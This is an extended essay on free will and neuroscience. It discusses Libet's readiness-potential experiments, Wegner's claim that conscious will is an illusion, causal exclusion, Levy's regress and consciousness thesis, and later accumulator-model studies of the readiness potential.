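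People can also cause an action while believing they did not. In facilitated communication, a helper holds the hand of a person with a severe speech disorder over a keyboard, supposedly without influencing what the person types. Clients who had hardly communicated before seemed to produce whole sentences. Researchers found that the helpers were choosing the letters, although many helpers sincerely believed they were not.

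Together these findings make a serious case. People can feel that they caused something when they did not, and can cause something without feeling that they did, so the feeling does not directly show what caused it. The helpers' behaviour also shows that people can produce elaborate, meaningful action through processes they know nothing about. In *Mind's Best Trick* (2003), Wegner adds Libet's finding that the conscious intention comes well after the brain events behind the RP. If unconscious processes can produce sentences and are already active before a simple finger movement, it may be simpler to suppose that they produce all action and that a separate process produces the feeling of will.

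Wegner writes that "it has to be one way or the other": either conscious will directs most of what we do and automatic actions are odd exceptions, or automatic processes are basic and the feeling of will is an addition. Mele sees no reason to accept this choice. Many actions could result from conscious intentions and automatic processes working together. For example, a pianist may intend to play a piece and leave most of the finger movements to habit.

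Nahmias objects that exceptions do not show what happens in normal cases. A helper may type without a feeling of will because the typing bypasses the usual route through conscious intention. The mouse experiment has a similar limitation. Participants misjudged their part in a movement the confederate made, so their intentions could still cause their own movements on other occasions. Visual illusions likewise show that seeing involves interpretation, but people usually see a chair because there is one in front of them.

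Mele proposes an experiment in which participants make a *conscious* decision to flex and then flex in response to it. If they can do this, the conscious decision, or its physical correlate, seems to be a cause of the movement, just as the start signal is in a reaction-time test. Wegner could answer that participants would believe they had followed the instruction even if unconscious activity had produced both the decision and the movement. The experiment would therefore need more evidence than the participants' own impression.

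Someone might also say that the participants would have flexed anyway, after an unconscious decision, so the conscious one did nothing. Mele replies with the case of Billy, whose sister drives him to work, where he arrives at noon. If she hadn't driven him, his brother would have, and Billy would have arrived at the same time, but his sister's driving still caused his arrival. Similarly, an unconscious back-up process could move the hand when the conscious intention was missing, and this could make a real causal chain through the intention look like a common cause.

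### Pockett's case

Pockett (2013) argues in *If Free Will Did Not Exist, It Would Be Necessary to Invent It* that people do not initiate voluntary actions consciously, and that the evidence for this is abundant and goes beyond the RP. With Suzanne Purdy, she found that when a movement follows a specific decision, the RP is much shorter and starts at about the same time as the reported decision. She accepts that this appears to restore the possibility that consciousness directly causes actions.

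Pockett rejects that possibility because, in other experiments, events after a movement changed when people said they had willed it. People who were led to believe that they moved later than they did also reported a later time of willing. She concludes that people probably do not experience initiating an action, but infer afterwards that they must have started it shortly before they moved.

Pockett's view is a more radical challenge than Libet's. Libet assumed that the students experienced wanting to move and asked when this occurred, whereas Pockett suggests that they may have had no experience of initiating the movement. But her evidence also weakens the timing argument. If people work out W after they have moved, W cannot establish that awareness came 350 ms after the RP began. The experiments cast doubt on the reports, but they don't show that no intention caused the movement, because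 a person can reconstruct the time of an event that really happened, as when someone works out from a receipt when they had lunch.

Pockett thinks that neuroscience has ruled out only the kinds of free will that require people to initiate actions consciously. She holds that a person consists of unconscious brain processes as well as consciousness, and that decisions to achieve some outcome at a loosely specified future time "are generally made consciously".

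In a 2004 article, Pockett defended the broader claim that consciousness itself, as distinct from the neural processing that accompanies it, may have no effects. Gomes, in *Is consciousness epiphenomenal?*, replies that this begs the question, because she assumes that consciousness is distinct from the processing. If a conscious intention is a kind of neural processing, it has whatever effects that processing has.

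In *Does Consciousness Cause Behavior?*, Parthemore quotes William Banks's question, "How could an idea move a muscle?" Banks says that ideas have no mass and no solid parts that could connect to a nerve cell. A physicalist can answer that a computer program has no mass either, but it can make a printer move because electrical states in the machine realise it. This answer works only if the physical states that realise the idea can cause the muscle to move.

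### When the neural basis is off the path

Nahmias thinks this is the real threat. He distinguishes three things Wegner might mean by calling conscious will an illusion. If Wegner means only that no non-physical soul moves the body, few scientists would disagree. If he means that no conscious state affects behaviour, he needs a philosophical argument that he does not give. Nahmias thinks Wegner mostly means a third view, which Nahmias calls "modular epiphenomenalism". On this view, one brain system produces actions, and another interprets them and produces the experience of will. The interpreting system receives information about what the person is doing but sends nothing back that could affect the action.

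Even if physicalism is true, an intention might not cause the movement. It could be an ordinary brain process on a side branch of the causal chain, with no influence on the hand. This possibility does not depend on Libet's order of events, because such a process could begin before motor preparation and still not affect the movement.

Nahmias doubts the brain works this way. He writes that nothing in the brain is completely isolated, and that it would be a miracle if the system that deliberates and forms plans did not influence the system that moves the body. He also thinks people often need to represent an action in order to hold it back or compare it with alternatives. For instance, someone who wants to keep an object's location secret may have to stop themselves from glancing at it.

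These are good reasons to think that conscious thought affects behaviour in general, but they are weaker evidence about the last fifth of a second before a wrist movement. A court stenographer's record usually has no effect on the testimony it records, but the judge may later ask to hear part of it and decide the case differently as a result. Similarly, awareness of an intention could come too late to affect one movement and still affect what the person does next.

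Schlosser thinks that Libet and many of his critics assume that free will requires people to initiate actions by forming conscious intentions. To test this assumption, he imagines a worst case, "universal delay", in which every time someone consciously considers reasons, makes a decision or forms an intention, earlier unconscious brain activity has already determined that they would. Even then, different reasons could lead to different intentions, and different intentions to different actions. Schlosser thinks this is enough for free will if the person is also free from constraints such as coercion.

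Universal delay is less damaging than modular epiphenomenalism in one respect. In Schlosser's scenario, every conscious event has unconscious causes, but the brain activity that realises it still leads to the next step. Under modular epiphenomenalism, the conscious intention plays no part in causing the action. Even then, a person's actions might vary with their reasons, because unconscious processes could respond to the reasons and produce both the action and a matching intention. Schlosser therefore needs more than a correlation between intentions and actions. He cites studies in which giving people reasons changed their intentions and, to a smaller extent, their behaviour.

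In *The neuroscientific study of free will* (2014), Schlosser also thinks that experimenters' definition of a free action relies on a false dichotomy between internal and external causes. In Mele's story about Filomena, a green light leads her to form an intention, and the intention leads her to press the accelerator. Her action has both an external and an internal cause, and the external one does not make it any less hers.

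### The exclusion argument

The neuroscientist Sam Harris says of choosing coffee over tea that "the choice was made for me by events in my brain". List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, think that remarks like this depend on an idea the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed for other purposes. Kim's exclusion argument is about whether mental states can cause anything if physical states already do all the causal work. List and Menzies adapt it to free will:

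1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. If an effect has a cause at some time, it also has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
3. Mental states are not identical to physical states, but they supervene on them, so they cannot differ without a physical difference.
4. If an effect has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else at that time causes it, unless the effect is overdetermined.
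5. Therefore no actions are free.

An overdetermined effect has two independent causes, as when two assassins shoot the same victim at once. Suppose that a student's intention caused her wrist to flex. By premise 2, a physical state at the same time was sufficient for the flexing. By premise 3, the intention is distinct from that state but depends on it, so the two are not independent and the flexing is not overdetermined. Premise 4 then implies that the intention did not cause the flexing.

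This argument is about an intention and the brain state that realises it at the same moment, so it does not depend on the RP. It would be just as strong if Libet had found that W came a full second before the RP. Someone who refutes the timing argument may therefore still have to explain how intentions can cause movements.

Physicalists who think intentions *are* brain states can reject premise 3. Kim himself preferred a reductive view of this kind. List and Menzies accept premise 3 because they think many different brain states can realise the same intention. They reject premise 4, for a reason that depends on what it means to be a cause.

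On one view, a cause produces its effect by exerting a force, as a moving billiard ball does when it strikes another. It can then seem that the brain state exerts all the force and the intention exerts none. On another view, a cause makes a difference to whether the effect occurs. The philosopher James Woodward developed a version of this view called interventionism, which holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first, without affecting the second by any other route. A light switch meets this condition because flipping it changes whether the lamp is on.

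List and Menzies require that the effect would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. Their example is a sealed flask that breaks because the water inside is boiling. The exact positions and motions of the molecules were sufficient to break it, but the flask would still have broken if the molecules had moved slightly differently while the water boiled. If the water had not boiled, the flask would have stayed intact. So the boiling made the difference, rather than the exact arrangement of molecules.

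The same may be true of an intention. Suppose any of a thousand slightly different firing patterns would realise a student's intention to flex her wrist now, and each would lead to flexing. Pattern 412 occurs. If it had not, pattern 411 or 413 probably would have, and her wrist would still have flexed, but it would not have flexed without the intention. The intention is therefore the difference-making cause, even though pattern 412 was sufficient for the movement. List and Menzies call such a relationship "realisation-insensitive". They could not draw this conclusion if only pattern 412 could have moved the wrist.

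Kim defended his principle by treating causes as things that produce their effects, so a supporter could say that List and Menzies have changed the subject. Boiling water, for example, doesn't push on the glass in addition to the push from its molecules. List and Menzies answer that scientists establish causes by finding out what makes a difference, and have no separate test for a productive force. That is a good reason to use their conception of causation when interpreting experiments, though it may not satisfy someone who wants to know what ultimately moves the hand.

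The philosopher Michael Baumgartner raises a more technical objection. An ideal intervention on the intention should not affect the movement by another route, but nobody can change an intention without also changing the brain state that realises it, so the change in the brain state may be what affects the movement. Woodward replied that it makes no sense to require researchers to hold the realising state fixed, because the intention cannot vary independently of it. Similarly, a test of whether boiling breaks flasks does not require stopping the boiling while keeping every molecule moving as before.

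If this reply succeeds, the brain state that realises an intention does not compete with it as a cause of the movement. But the early activity behind the RP may be a different brain process that begins before the intention and could move the hand by a separate route. In the invented common-cause case, changing the intention leaves the rate of movement at 46 per cent, so by Woodward's test the intention is not a cause of it. List and Menzies accept that whether a mental state makes the difference to an action is an empirical question that psychological experiments should be able to answer.

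## Earlier decisions and the regress of conscious control

Even if future experiments showed that unconscious brain activity started every movement Libet's students made, some philosophers of action would still see no threat to free will. Neil Levy argues that nobody could have the kind of conscious control the students would have lacked. Others say that the students exercised conscious control earlier, when they agreed to flex their wrists.

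### Levy's regress

In "Libet's impossible demand" (2005), Levy examines the assumption that only consciously initiated actions can be free. Many people who doubt free will because of Libet's experiment think that someone who isn't conscious of forming an intention lacks the right kind of control over it. Levy's objection to this runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that people control only what they consciously initiate.
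2. To control an act, a person must control the forming of the intention behind it.
3. So the person must consciously initiate the forming of that intention.
4. But this initiating is a further thing the person does, so they must control it too, and therefore consciously initiate it.
5. The same is true of every earlier step, so controlling a single act would take an endless series of conscious initiations.
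6. Nobody can carry out such a series, so on this supposition nobody controls anything.

The argument uses none of Libet's measurements. If W (the reported time of wanting to move) had come a second before the readiness potential (RP), the student would still not have consciously initiated the start of the decision. Levy concludes that the experiment adds no separate challenge to freedom. If the supposition is false, the order of events Libet found doesn't matter, and if it is true, free will is impossible whatever the order.

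Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind*. If an act is voluntary only because an act of will precedes it, we can ask whether the act of will was voluntary. If it was, another act of will must have preceded it, and so on. If it wasn't, it is hard to see how it could make anything else voluntary. Ryle concluded that there are no such acts of will. Levy's argument is compatible with decisions and intentions, and is only against the demand that people consciously start them.

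If each conscious initiation took 100 ms, nobody could finish an endless series of them. But Levy thinks the obstacle is conceptual rather than practical, and a faster mind shows why he may be right. Suppose each initiation took half as long as the one it led to, so that, counting backwards, they lasted 100 ms, 50 ms, 25 ms and so on. The whole infinite series would fit into 200 ms, and every step would have a conscious initiation before it. Unconscious brain activity could still have caused the entire series, so someone who thinks that unconscious origins take away control should be just as worried about this mind as about Libet's students.

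### MacKay's autopilot and Rugg's question

Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, had made a related point in a response to Libet's 1985 article. An autopilot controls a plane by comparing its course with the one the crew has set and adjusting the controls to reduce the difference. It doesn't control the currents in its own circuits, because its control of the plane consists in those currents, but nobody would conclude that it fails to control the plane. Similarly, a person who controls their hand doesn't also have to control the brain activity they use to control it.

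An autopilot isn't conscious and nobody blames it for a crash, so the sort of control it has is not enough for free will. A follower of Wegner could also say that the students' conscious intentions were like a cockpit display that shows what the autopilot is doing. MacKay gives a good reason to think that the students, as whole people, controlled their wrists, but he does not show that their conscious intentions were part of the control system.

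The psychologist Michael Rugg asked in his 1985 response whether people can observe the origins of any mental process. Deciding, like other mental acts, begins in ways the person doesn't notice. Someone trying to remember a neighbour's name may suddenly think of "Marguerite" without knowing how it came to mind. Velmans, who holds a similar view, adds that the order of someone's conscious thoughts gives some insight into how they are solving a problem or making a plan. People therefore have more insight into a long deliberation than into a sudden urge, although they still can't observe where each thought comes from.

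If Rugg is right, it was normal for the students not to notice what led to their wrist movements. But this explains only part of Libet's result. A person can fail to notice what led to a decision and still notice the decision at once, as happens with the neighbour's name. Libet claimed that for about a third of a second, the students were unaware even that they were about to act.

### How much the sceptic has to demand

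A sceptic may not require conscious initiation at every level. The philosopher Stephen Morris states a much weaker requirement, that a controlled action be "in some way the result of a conscious decision". One conscious decision would be enough, and it wouldn't have to result from another. Premise 1 of the timing argument is stricter, because it excludes any earlier process specific to the act, but it too requires only one conscious start.

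| What control requires | Does it lead to a regress? | Does Libet's order of events matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious initiation of the act and of every step leading to it | Yes | No, because nobody could meet the requirement anyway |
| One conscious initiation, with no earlier unconscious process specific to the act | No | Yes, if the RP and W are good measures |
| A conscious decision somewhere among the causes of the act | No | Not by itself, because the decision could come before or after the RP |

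The regress therefore does not show that premise 1 is impossible to satisfy. An abrupt conscious intention would satisfy it, and experimenters could look for such intentions. Levy's title overstates his case against a sceptic who requires conscious initiation only once.

Levy can still ask why a single conscious start would matter. A student does not seem to have more control over an intention that came from nowhere than over one that grew out of their wants and plans. The sceptic can answer that a conscious decision is a natural place to stop tracing control back, because the person makes the decision, while the events before it merely happen to them. But if Rugg is right that decisions also begin unnoticed, the sceptic has to explain why an unnoticed start undermines control of a movement but not of a decision.

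Levy's book *Neuroethics* (2007) goes further and argues that the power to intervene consciously would make people less free. Yoshida (2008), in *Seminar "Reading Levy's Neuroethics"*, summarises the argument. The "decision constraint" is Levy's name for the supposed requirement that people can actively change a decision up to the last microsecond. He thinks most philosophers who reply to Libet and Wegner try to show that people might meet this constraint, and he calls that "wasted effort".

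Levy bases this on a distinction between weighing reasons and weighting them. Suppose a woman has to choose between a well-paid job abroad and a worse one near her ill father. She weighs her reasons if she tries to find out how much the money and her father matter to her, given her values and plans. She weights them if she simply assigns them an importance, regardless of how much they already mattered to her. Levy thinks a conscious power to intervene would be a power to weight reasons, so decisions made with it would be arbitrary and therefore not free.

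This argument works well when one option clearly matters more to the person. It is less convincing for what Balaguer calls torn decisions, in which the person's reasons don't settle what to do. If the woman has thought for weeks and still finds the two jobs equally attractive, giving more weight to one doesn't override anything she cares about. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that people make some free decisions this way, giving their reasons weight by deciding. Levy needs a separate argument against Nozick. But Nozick's view doesn't help the timing argument much, because Libet's students had no competing reasons to weight.

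A sceptic could also accept the regress and conclude that nobody is free. Galen Strawson, who has defended a view of this kind, argues that people act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their acts they would have to be responsible for the way they are. They would need to have chosen it, but an earlier self would have made that choice, and they would have to be responsible for that self too. Levy's regress doesn't refute such a sceptic, since he concludes only that free will is impossible if control requires conscious initiation all the way back. But Libet's experiment doesn't support this sceptic either, because the sceptic's argument would apply equally to a mind whose decisions always came before its motor preparation.

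Levy is himself a sceptic about moral responsibility, though for other reasons. Caruso (2015) reports in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* that Levy argued in a 2011 book that luck prevents anyone from ever being morally responsible, and that he has not changed his mind. His objection to Libet is therefore that the experiment is the wrong evidence against free will, not that free will exists.

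Ota's argument about how people experience their own agency avoids the regress. A single conscious start with no prior cause is possible, so an experiment could in principle show that people who seem to experience one are mistaken.

### Decisions made in advance

Mele contrasts proximal intentions with distal ones, which are intentions to do something later. The philosopher Élisabeth Pacherie adds a third level, the motor intention. In her account, a distal intention sets a goal and a rough plan, a proximal intention fits the plan to the present situation, and a motor intention specifies details of the movement, such as how far and how fast the fingers bend.

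Libet's students had a distal intention before the experimenters recorded any RPs, because they had consciously agreed to sit in the chair, watch the spot and flex when they felt like it. Risto Näätänen and Bruno Breitmeyer both made this point in their 1985 responses to Libet. The students made about 1,480 movements in the tabulated series but came for no more than eight sessions each, so a single decision to cooperate could have led to dozens of movements.

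That decision made a difference to what happened. If the students had refused to take part, they would not have flexed their wrists abruptly dozens of times in a morning. The decision also helps to explain why they had urges to flex a wrist rather than, say, to whistle. On the account of causation that List and Menzies defend, it is one of the causes of each movement.

The students' decision left open exactly when they would move. A babysitter might similarly decide at eight o'clock to go upstairs if the baby cries. When the baby cries at 9:14, she is on the stairs before she has thought about it. She didn't choose the moment, and her legs may have begun to move before she was aware of intending to go, but she went because she had consciously decided to earlier. In Libet's experiment the cue was an urge instead of a cry. Experimenters have since studied such if-then plans directly.

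A distal intention also guides planning before the time comes to act. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions about the future settle a question, so that people stop reconsidering it and start working out the details. Someone who has decided to fly to Lisbon in May looks for a hotel there and turns down a dinner invitation for the same week. Much of the conscious control people have over their lives seems to be of this kind, and none of it depends on when they become aware of an intention in the half-second before a movement.

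### Libet's answer about planned acts

Libet replied that planning an act is different from performing it. A person can deliberate all day and never act, so something further must turn a plan into a movement. He called this the process of acting now, and thought it begins unconsciously whether or not the person has planned the act. His evidence came from the type I series, in which students recalled some planning but the RP still began well before W.

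He was right that a distal intention doesn't move a hand by itself. The babysitter could have forgotten her plan or changed her mind, and something in her brain had to start her legs moving at 9:14 rather than 9:20. Anyone who claims that people consciously choose the moment of each planned movement still has to answer Libet.

But the earlier decision still matters even though the last step starts unconsciously. Someone who writes a will doesn't choose when it takes effect and isn't conscious when it does, yet the will determines who gets the house. Libet's answer would undermine the students' earlier control only if the final process ignored what they had decided. In fact, they flexed the right hand abruptly, as the experimenters had asked.

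His evidence about planned movements is also weaker than it looks. W came only 41 ms earlier on average in the type I series than in the type II series, but most of the type I movements were apparently unplanned too. Suppose a student had planned 10 of the 40 movements in a series and W for the other 30 matched the type II average of 192 ms. W for the planned movements would then have to average 356 ms to bring the series average up to the type I figure of 233 ms. The real proportions might be quite different, so the published averages can't show that awareness comes equally late for planned and unplanned movements. Even an average of 356 ms would fall well after the start of a type I RP.

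A sceptic has a better reply than Libet's, which is that the decision to take part was also a brain event with unconscious causes. Nobody recorded the students' brains while they were agreeing, but a recording might well have shown relevant activity beforehand. If any unconscious origin destroys control, moving conscious control back from the wrist movement to the agreement doesn't help. Defenders of distal intentions therefore have to deny that every unconscious origin destroys control, and Levy's regress gives them a reason to do so. They can then favour the earlier decision because the students understood what they were agreeing to and could consider reasons for and against it.

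### Arbitrary movements and morally significant choices

The philosopher Robyn Waller doubts that wrist movements are the right actions to study. She argues that the actions that matter in debates about free will typically involve a conscious decision, whether proximal or distal, and are connected to the person's reasons. Experimenters have mostly studied simple movements that they told people to make, or choices between options that people have no reason to prefer. She recommends experiments on skilled actions and moral choices instead. In the encyclopedia article *Free Will*, Levy (2024) lists a similar criticism from Adina Roskies, that arbitrary actions are poor models of free ones.

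Mele's objection to generalising from Libet concerned indifference, and Waller adds the issue of moral significance. A choice can be morally significant even when the person has no reason to prefer either option, as may happen when someone must fire one of two equally guilty employees. A finger movement that is trivial in a laboratory can be terrible when it pulls a trigger. Its moral importance depends on what the person knows and why they move, which the RP and W don't measure.

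Libet's result may not extend to moral choices, as Waller points out, but this does not establish that moral choices begin consciously. If the brain prepares every bodily movement in much the same way, the movement that carries out a moral choice may also begin before the person is aware of intending it. Waller can accept this and say that the moral choice came earlier, but her point then depends on the reply that appeals to distal intentions.

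### Awareness of what one is doing

Some acts follow no earlier decision. A man who insults a colleague during an argument may never have planned to, but most people would still hold him responsible. Levy's later work on responsibility applies to such cases because it requires the person to be aware of what he is doing but does not require the act to start consciously.

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Levy defends what he calls the consciousness thesis, which holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. Caruso explains that this means the facts as the person takes them to be. Suppose a nurse injects poison from a bottle that someone else has labelled as medicine. She isn't conscious of anything that makes her act bad, so on this thesis she isn't to blame. If she injects harmless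 water believing it is poison, the thesis does not excuse her.

"Conscious" here means only that the person can easily call the information to mind, without a leading question, and that the information is already influencing what they do. They don't have to be thinking about it or feel anything in particular. King (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, likewise holds that people are excused because they are unaware of what they are doing, not because their experience lacks felt qualities. The man in the argument meets Levy's condition if he knows that his remark is cruel and could readily say so.

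Levy uses the global workspace theory of consciousness, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, to explain why this awareness matters. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to many of its systems. King lists systems for planning, decision-making, speech, long-term memory and emotion. Levy argues that information confined to a few systems can guide only fairly rigid behaviour. Once it is widely available, the person's other beliefs and values can affect what they do about it. He thinks the act expresses the person's own attitudes and responds to the full range of their reasons only when this is the case.

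He illustrates the alternative with Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in May 1987 got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home, choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks said he had been sleepwalking. He had a history of it, as did many of his relatives, and two sleep recordings showed abnormal sleep. The court acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal. In a milder case, a woman who had taken a sleeping drug sent three emails in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks, and remembered none of it.

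Levy suggests that such people follow "action scripts", well-practised chains of movements in which each step triggers the next, as in changing gear. A script can run without the information that would normally stop it. If this is right, Parks could drive a car without being able to bring his other attitudes to bear on what he was doing. The man who insulted his colleague could bring his other attitudes to bear on what he said, even if he became aware of deciding to speak only after his brain had begun to prepare the words.

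This is why Levy considers a delay in becoming aware of a decision irrelevant to whether the decision is free. On his view, consciousness brings information together but does not have to form the decision. He adds that nobody who requires consciousness at the moment of decision has yet developed a model of what difference it would make. Libet's proposed veto doesn't meet this challenge, because it concerns what awareness can do after the decision to act.

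Scientific findings could still threaten responsibility under the consciousness thesis. Levy wants it to be true that people's conscious consideration of reasons affects what they do, and experiments could count against that. In the encyclopedia article, he considers findings from social psychology a more relevant threat. People often don't know what causes their decisions, and might reject those causes if they did. A manager might turn down an applicant because of her accent while sincerely believing that her qualifications were the problem. The decision would then not reflect his own assessment of the reasons, however early he became aware of it. Levy is cautious about how common this is, because different measures of unconscious bias agree only modestly with one another and predict behaviour poorly, and people have reasonable insight into their own biases.

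In a 2012 book, Caruso argued that an action is free only if consciousness takes part in forming the person's intentions and goals. He later came to think that something close to Levy's thesis is more accurate, and that the neuroscientific challenge to conscious will has little relevance to free will.

Matt King and Peter Carruthers argue that people are never directly conscious of their own beliefs, desires and intentions, so a theory of responsibility shouldn't require such consciousness. Levy, in *A role for consciousness after all*, replies that their evidence need not worry philosophers. In any case, the consciousness thesis requires awareness of facts about the act. The man in the argument has to know that his remark will hurt, and he can know this without being directly conscious of his desire to be cruel.

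Negligence is a harder case for Levy. *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of his 2014 book, notes that it sometimes seems right to blame negligent people who don't know they are doing wrong. George Sher describes a mother, Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A problem there distracts her, and she forgets the dog and returns much later to find it unconscious. She never knowingly did anything wrong, but many people would blame her. Sher thinks she can be responsible if she forgot because of the same psychological make-up that normally enables her to respond to reasons.

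Angela Smith reaches a similar conclusion about someone who forgets a close friend's birthday. The person didn't choose to forget, but forgetting may show how little the friend matters to them, and the friend can reasonably resent that. Smith holds that people are responsible for what reflects their judgments about what is important, including attitudes they never chose and didn't notice.

Levy has to say that Alessandra is not to blame unless she was knowingly at fault earlier. He accepts that people are responsible less often than they suppose, and Caruso reports that Levy hopes his thesis will reduce unjust blame. But people can also forget for reasons that don't reflect what they value, such as tiredness, so Smith needs a way to tell these cases apart. If Smith or Sher is right, people can be responsible for an act even when they are unaware of what makes it wrong, which is a larger gap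 in awareness than noticing an intention 350 ms late.

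## Experiments that time brain activity and awareness

The delay of about 350 ms is only as reliable as the measurements of the start of the readiness potential (RP) and of W, the reported time of wanting to move. Premise 2 of the timing argument requires the start of the RP to mark the start of processes specific to the movement, and premise 3 requires W to give the time of the conscious intention. Later experimenters have mostly found the same order of events as Libet but have also found reasons to doubt both measurements.

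### A ramp without an early decision

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) presents a mathematical model in which activity in the brain's motor areas constantly drifts up and down, and someone who has agreed to press a button does so when the activity happens to reach a threshold. Eccles had also explained the readiness potential by fluctuations, but unlike this model, his explanation included a non-physical intention that made use of them.

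The model follows one quantity, *x*, which represents how close the motor system is to starting the movement. In each small step of time Δt, *x* changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

*I* is a constant push towards the threshold. This push, now usually called the "imperative", represents the demand of the task, since participants know they are supposed to move before long. *k* is a leak, which drains away more of *x* the higher *x* climbs. ξ is a random number drawn at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and *c* scales that number. The movement begins when *x* reaches the threshold.

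Schurger and colleagues used *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298, with time in seconds. Without the random kicks, *x* would climb towards *I*/*k*, or 0.22, and never reach the threshold. The kicks eventually make it fluctuate around 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so an ordinary chance rise can take it past the threshold. Because the leak is slow, a chance rise or fall takes about 1.4 seconds to shrink by half.

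Because the fluctuations are slow, *x* is usually already fairly high just before it crosses the threshold. The table shows four invented trials, aligned at the moment *x* crosses a threshold of 30.

| | 2,000 ms before | 1,500 ms before | 1,000 ms before | 500 ms before | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 26 | 17 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Trial B | 11 | 20 | 27 | 21 | 30 |
| Trial C | 19 | 12 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
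| Trial D | 16 | 25 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| Average | 18 | 18.5 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

None of these trials rises steadily, and nothing in particular happens 1,500 ms before the crossing. Yet the average climbs faster and faster from about then, much like an upside-down RP, because every trial ends at a moment when *x* was high. Rises that faded are missing from the end of the average because no movement followed them.

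To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had 16 people do Libet's task 50 times each. They set the model's push, leak and threshold to best match how long people waited before pressing the button. Without further adjustment, the model's average curve closely matched the recorded RP from 3 seconds to 150 ms before the press (r² = 0.96).

They then added clicks at unpredictable times, and participants had to press as soon as they heard one. If the motor system is always fluctuating, some clicks should arrive when it is already near the threshold, and participants should respond to those quickly. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative on trials with fast responses than on trials with slow ones. Participants couldn't have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict. The fast responses also didn't come later in the trial than the slow ones, so a growing readiness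 to move doesn't explain them.

If the model is right, the brain commits to moving only about 150 ms before the button press, and the participants' average W was 152 ms before it. They would then have reported the time of the decision quite accurately. Libet's gap would come from mistaking earlier fluctuations for a decision, and premise 2 would be false.

The model doesn't show that conscious intentions cause movements, though. Schurger and colleagues distinguish the threshold crossing from the conscious decision and leave open whether that decision has any effect. They also accept that they showed only that the RP could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does.

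### Rival explanations of the ramp

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that nobody has measured these fluctuations directly on single trials and traced them to a movement. They also object to calling the model noise-driven. In their simulations, the constant push had contributed 0.7 units on average when *x* reached the threshold, while the random kicks had contributed about zero. When they set the push to zero and adjusted the threshold, the model still produced an RP but no longer matched how long people waited.

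The random kicks average zero because on long trials they mostly hold *x* back. But the push is the same on every trial, so the kicks still account for all the variation in when people move. The kicks could therefore explain why someone moved at 9 seconds rather than 6, while the push explains why they moved at all. The push plausibly comes from the participant's earlier decision to cooperate, which would give that decision a continuing role in each movement.

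Bogler and colleagues also describe a "ballistic" model, in which *x* rises in a straight line without fluctuating during the trial. Chance sets only its starting point and slope at the beginning of each trial. Similarly, the time a bath takes to overflow depends on how much water was already in it and how far someone opened the tap. This model also gives realistic waiting times and a reasonable RP, and implies that people will respond faster to a click when *x* is high.

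The two models have very different consequences for the timing argument. In the ballistic model, the start of the trial, often several seconds before W, fixes when the movement will occur. That would threaten conscious control of timing more seriously than Libet's result does. Both models fit the RP, so a good fit cannot rule out the ballistic model.

The signal's variability between trials provides another test. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a tedious wait for a visual target with people who skipped when told to. Variability fell more before the self-initiated actions. The accumulator model can reproduce this only if its noise decreases as the action approaches, which the 2012 version did not include. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness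 Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, changed the noise differently, making the random inputs change slowly, as electrical noise in the brain does.

Other researchers doubt that the RP is specific to movement. Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller (2010) asked people to decide, on hearing a tone, whether to press a key. The brain activity before the tone was no stronger when they went on to press than when they didn't. Libet's data lack this comparison. The result suggests that some of the early negativity reflects general involvement in the task. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, describes work by Alexander and colleagues in which an RP preceded decisions that people made without moving. Its size did not differ significantly when people moved.

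The RP may also reflect what people expect the movement to cause. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, had 36 people press a button and varied how well they could predict what they would perceive next. They interpret the RP as partly a prediction of that outcome. Expecting a sound is not part of preparing to move a finger, so on this interpretation too, the RP may not start when motor preparation does.

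Each of these explanations could be true of part of the RP. The early RP appears over both sides of the head, but it becomes stronger over the side opposite the moving hand in the last few hundred milliseconds. Schurger and colleagues apply their model only to the period before the last 150 ms and treat the rest as the brain carrying out the movement. A defender of Libet could base the timing argument on the late, one-sided part alone.

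### Trials with early and late W

In 1999, Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer tried to find out which part of the RP is more closely related to awareness. They isolated the one-sided part, called the lateralised readiness potential (LRP), by subtracting the signal over one side of the head from the signal over the other. By the time the LRP begins, the brain has selected which hand to move.

Single recordings were too noisy to show when either signal began, so Haggard and Eimer split each person's trials at that person's median W and averaged the early and late halves separately. If the RP causes the conscious intention, trials with an early W should have an early RP. In Haggard and Libet's exchange, Haggard reports that the RP began later on those trials. The LRP, however, began earlier. The times are in milliseconds before the movement, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

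| Trials | LRP onset | Average W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early W | 906 | 530 | 376 |
| Late W | 713 | 179 | 534 |

Haggard took this to rule out the RP, but not the LRP, as the cause of conscious intention. However, the timing argument requires only that the RP mark an earlier start to the processes behind the movement, not that it cause the intention. The LRP also begins well before W and is specific to one hand, so it would suit Schlosser's version of the argument better than the RP does.

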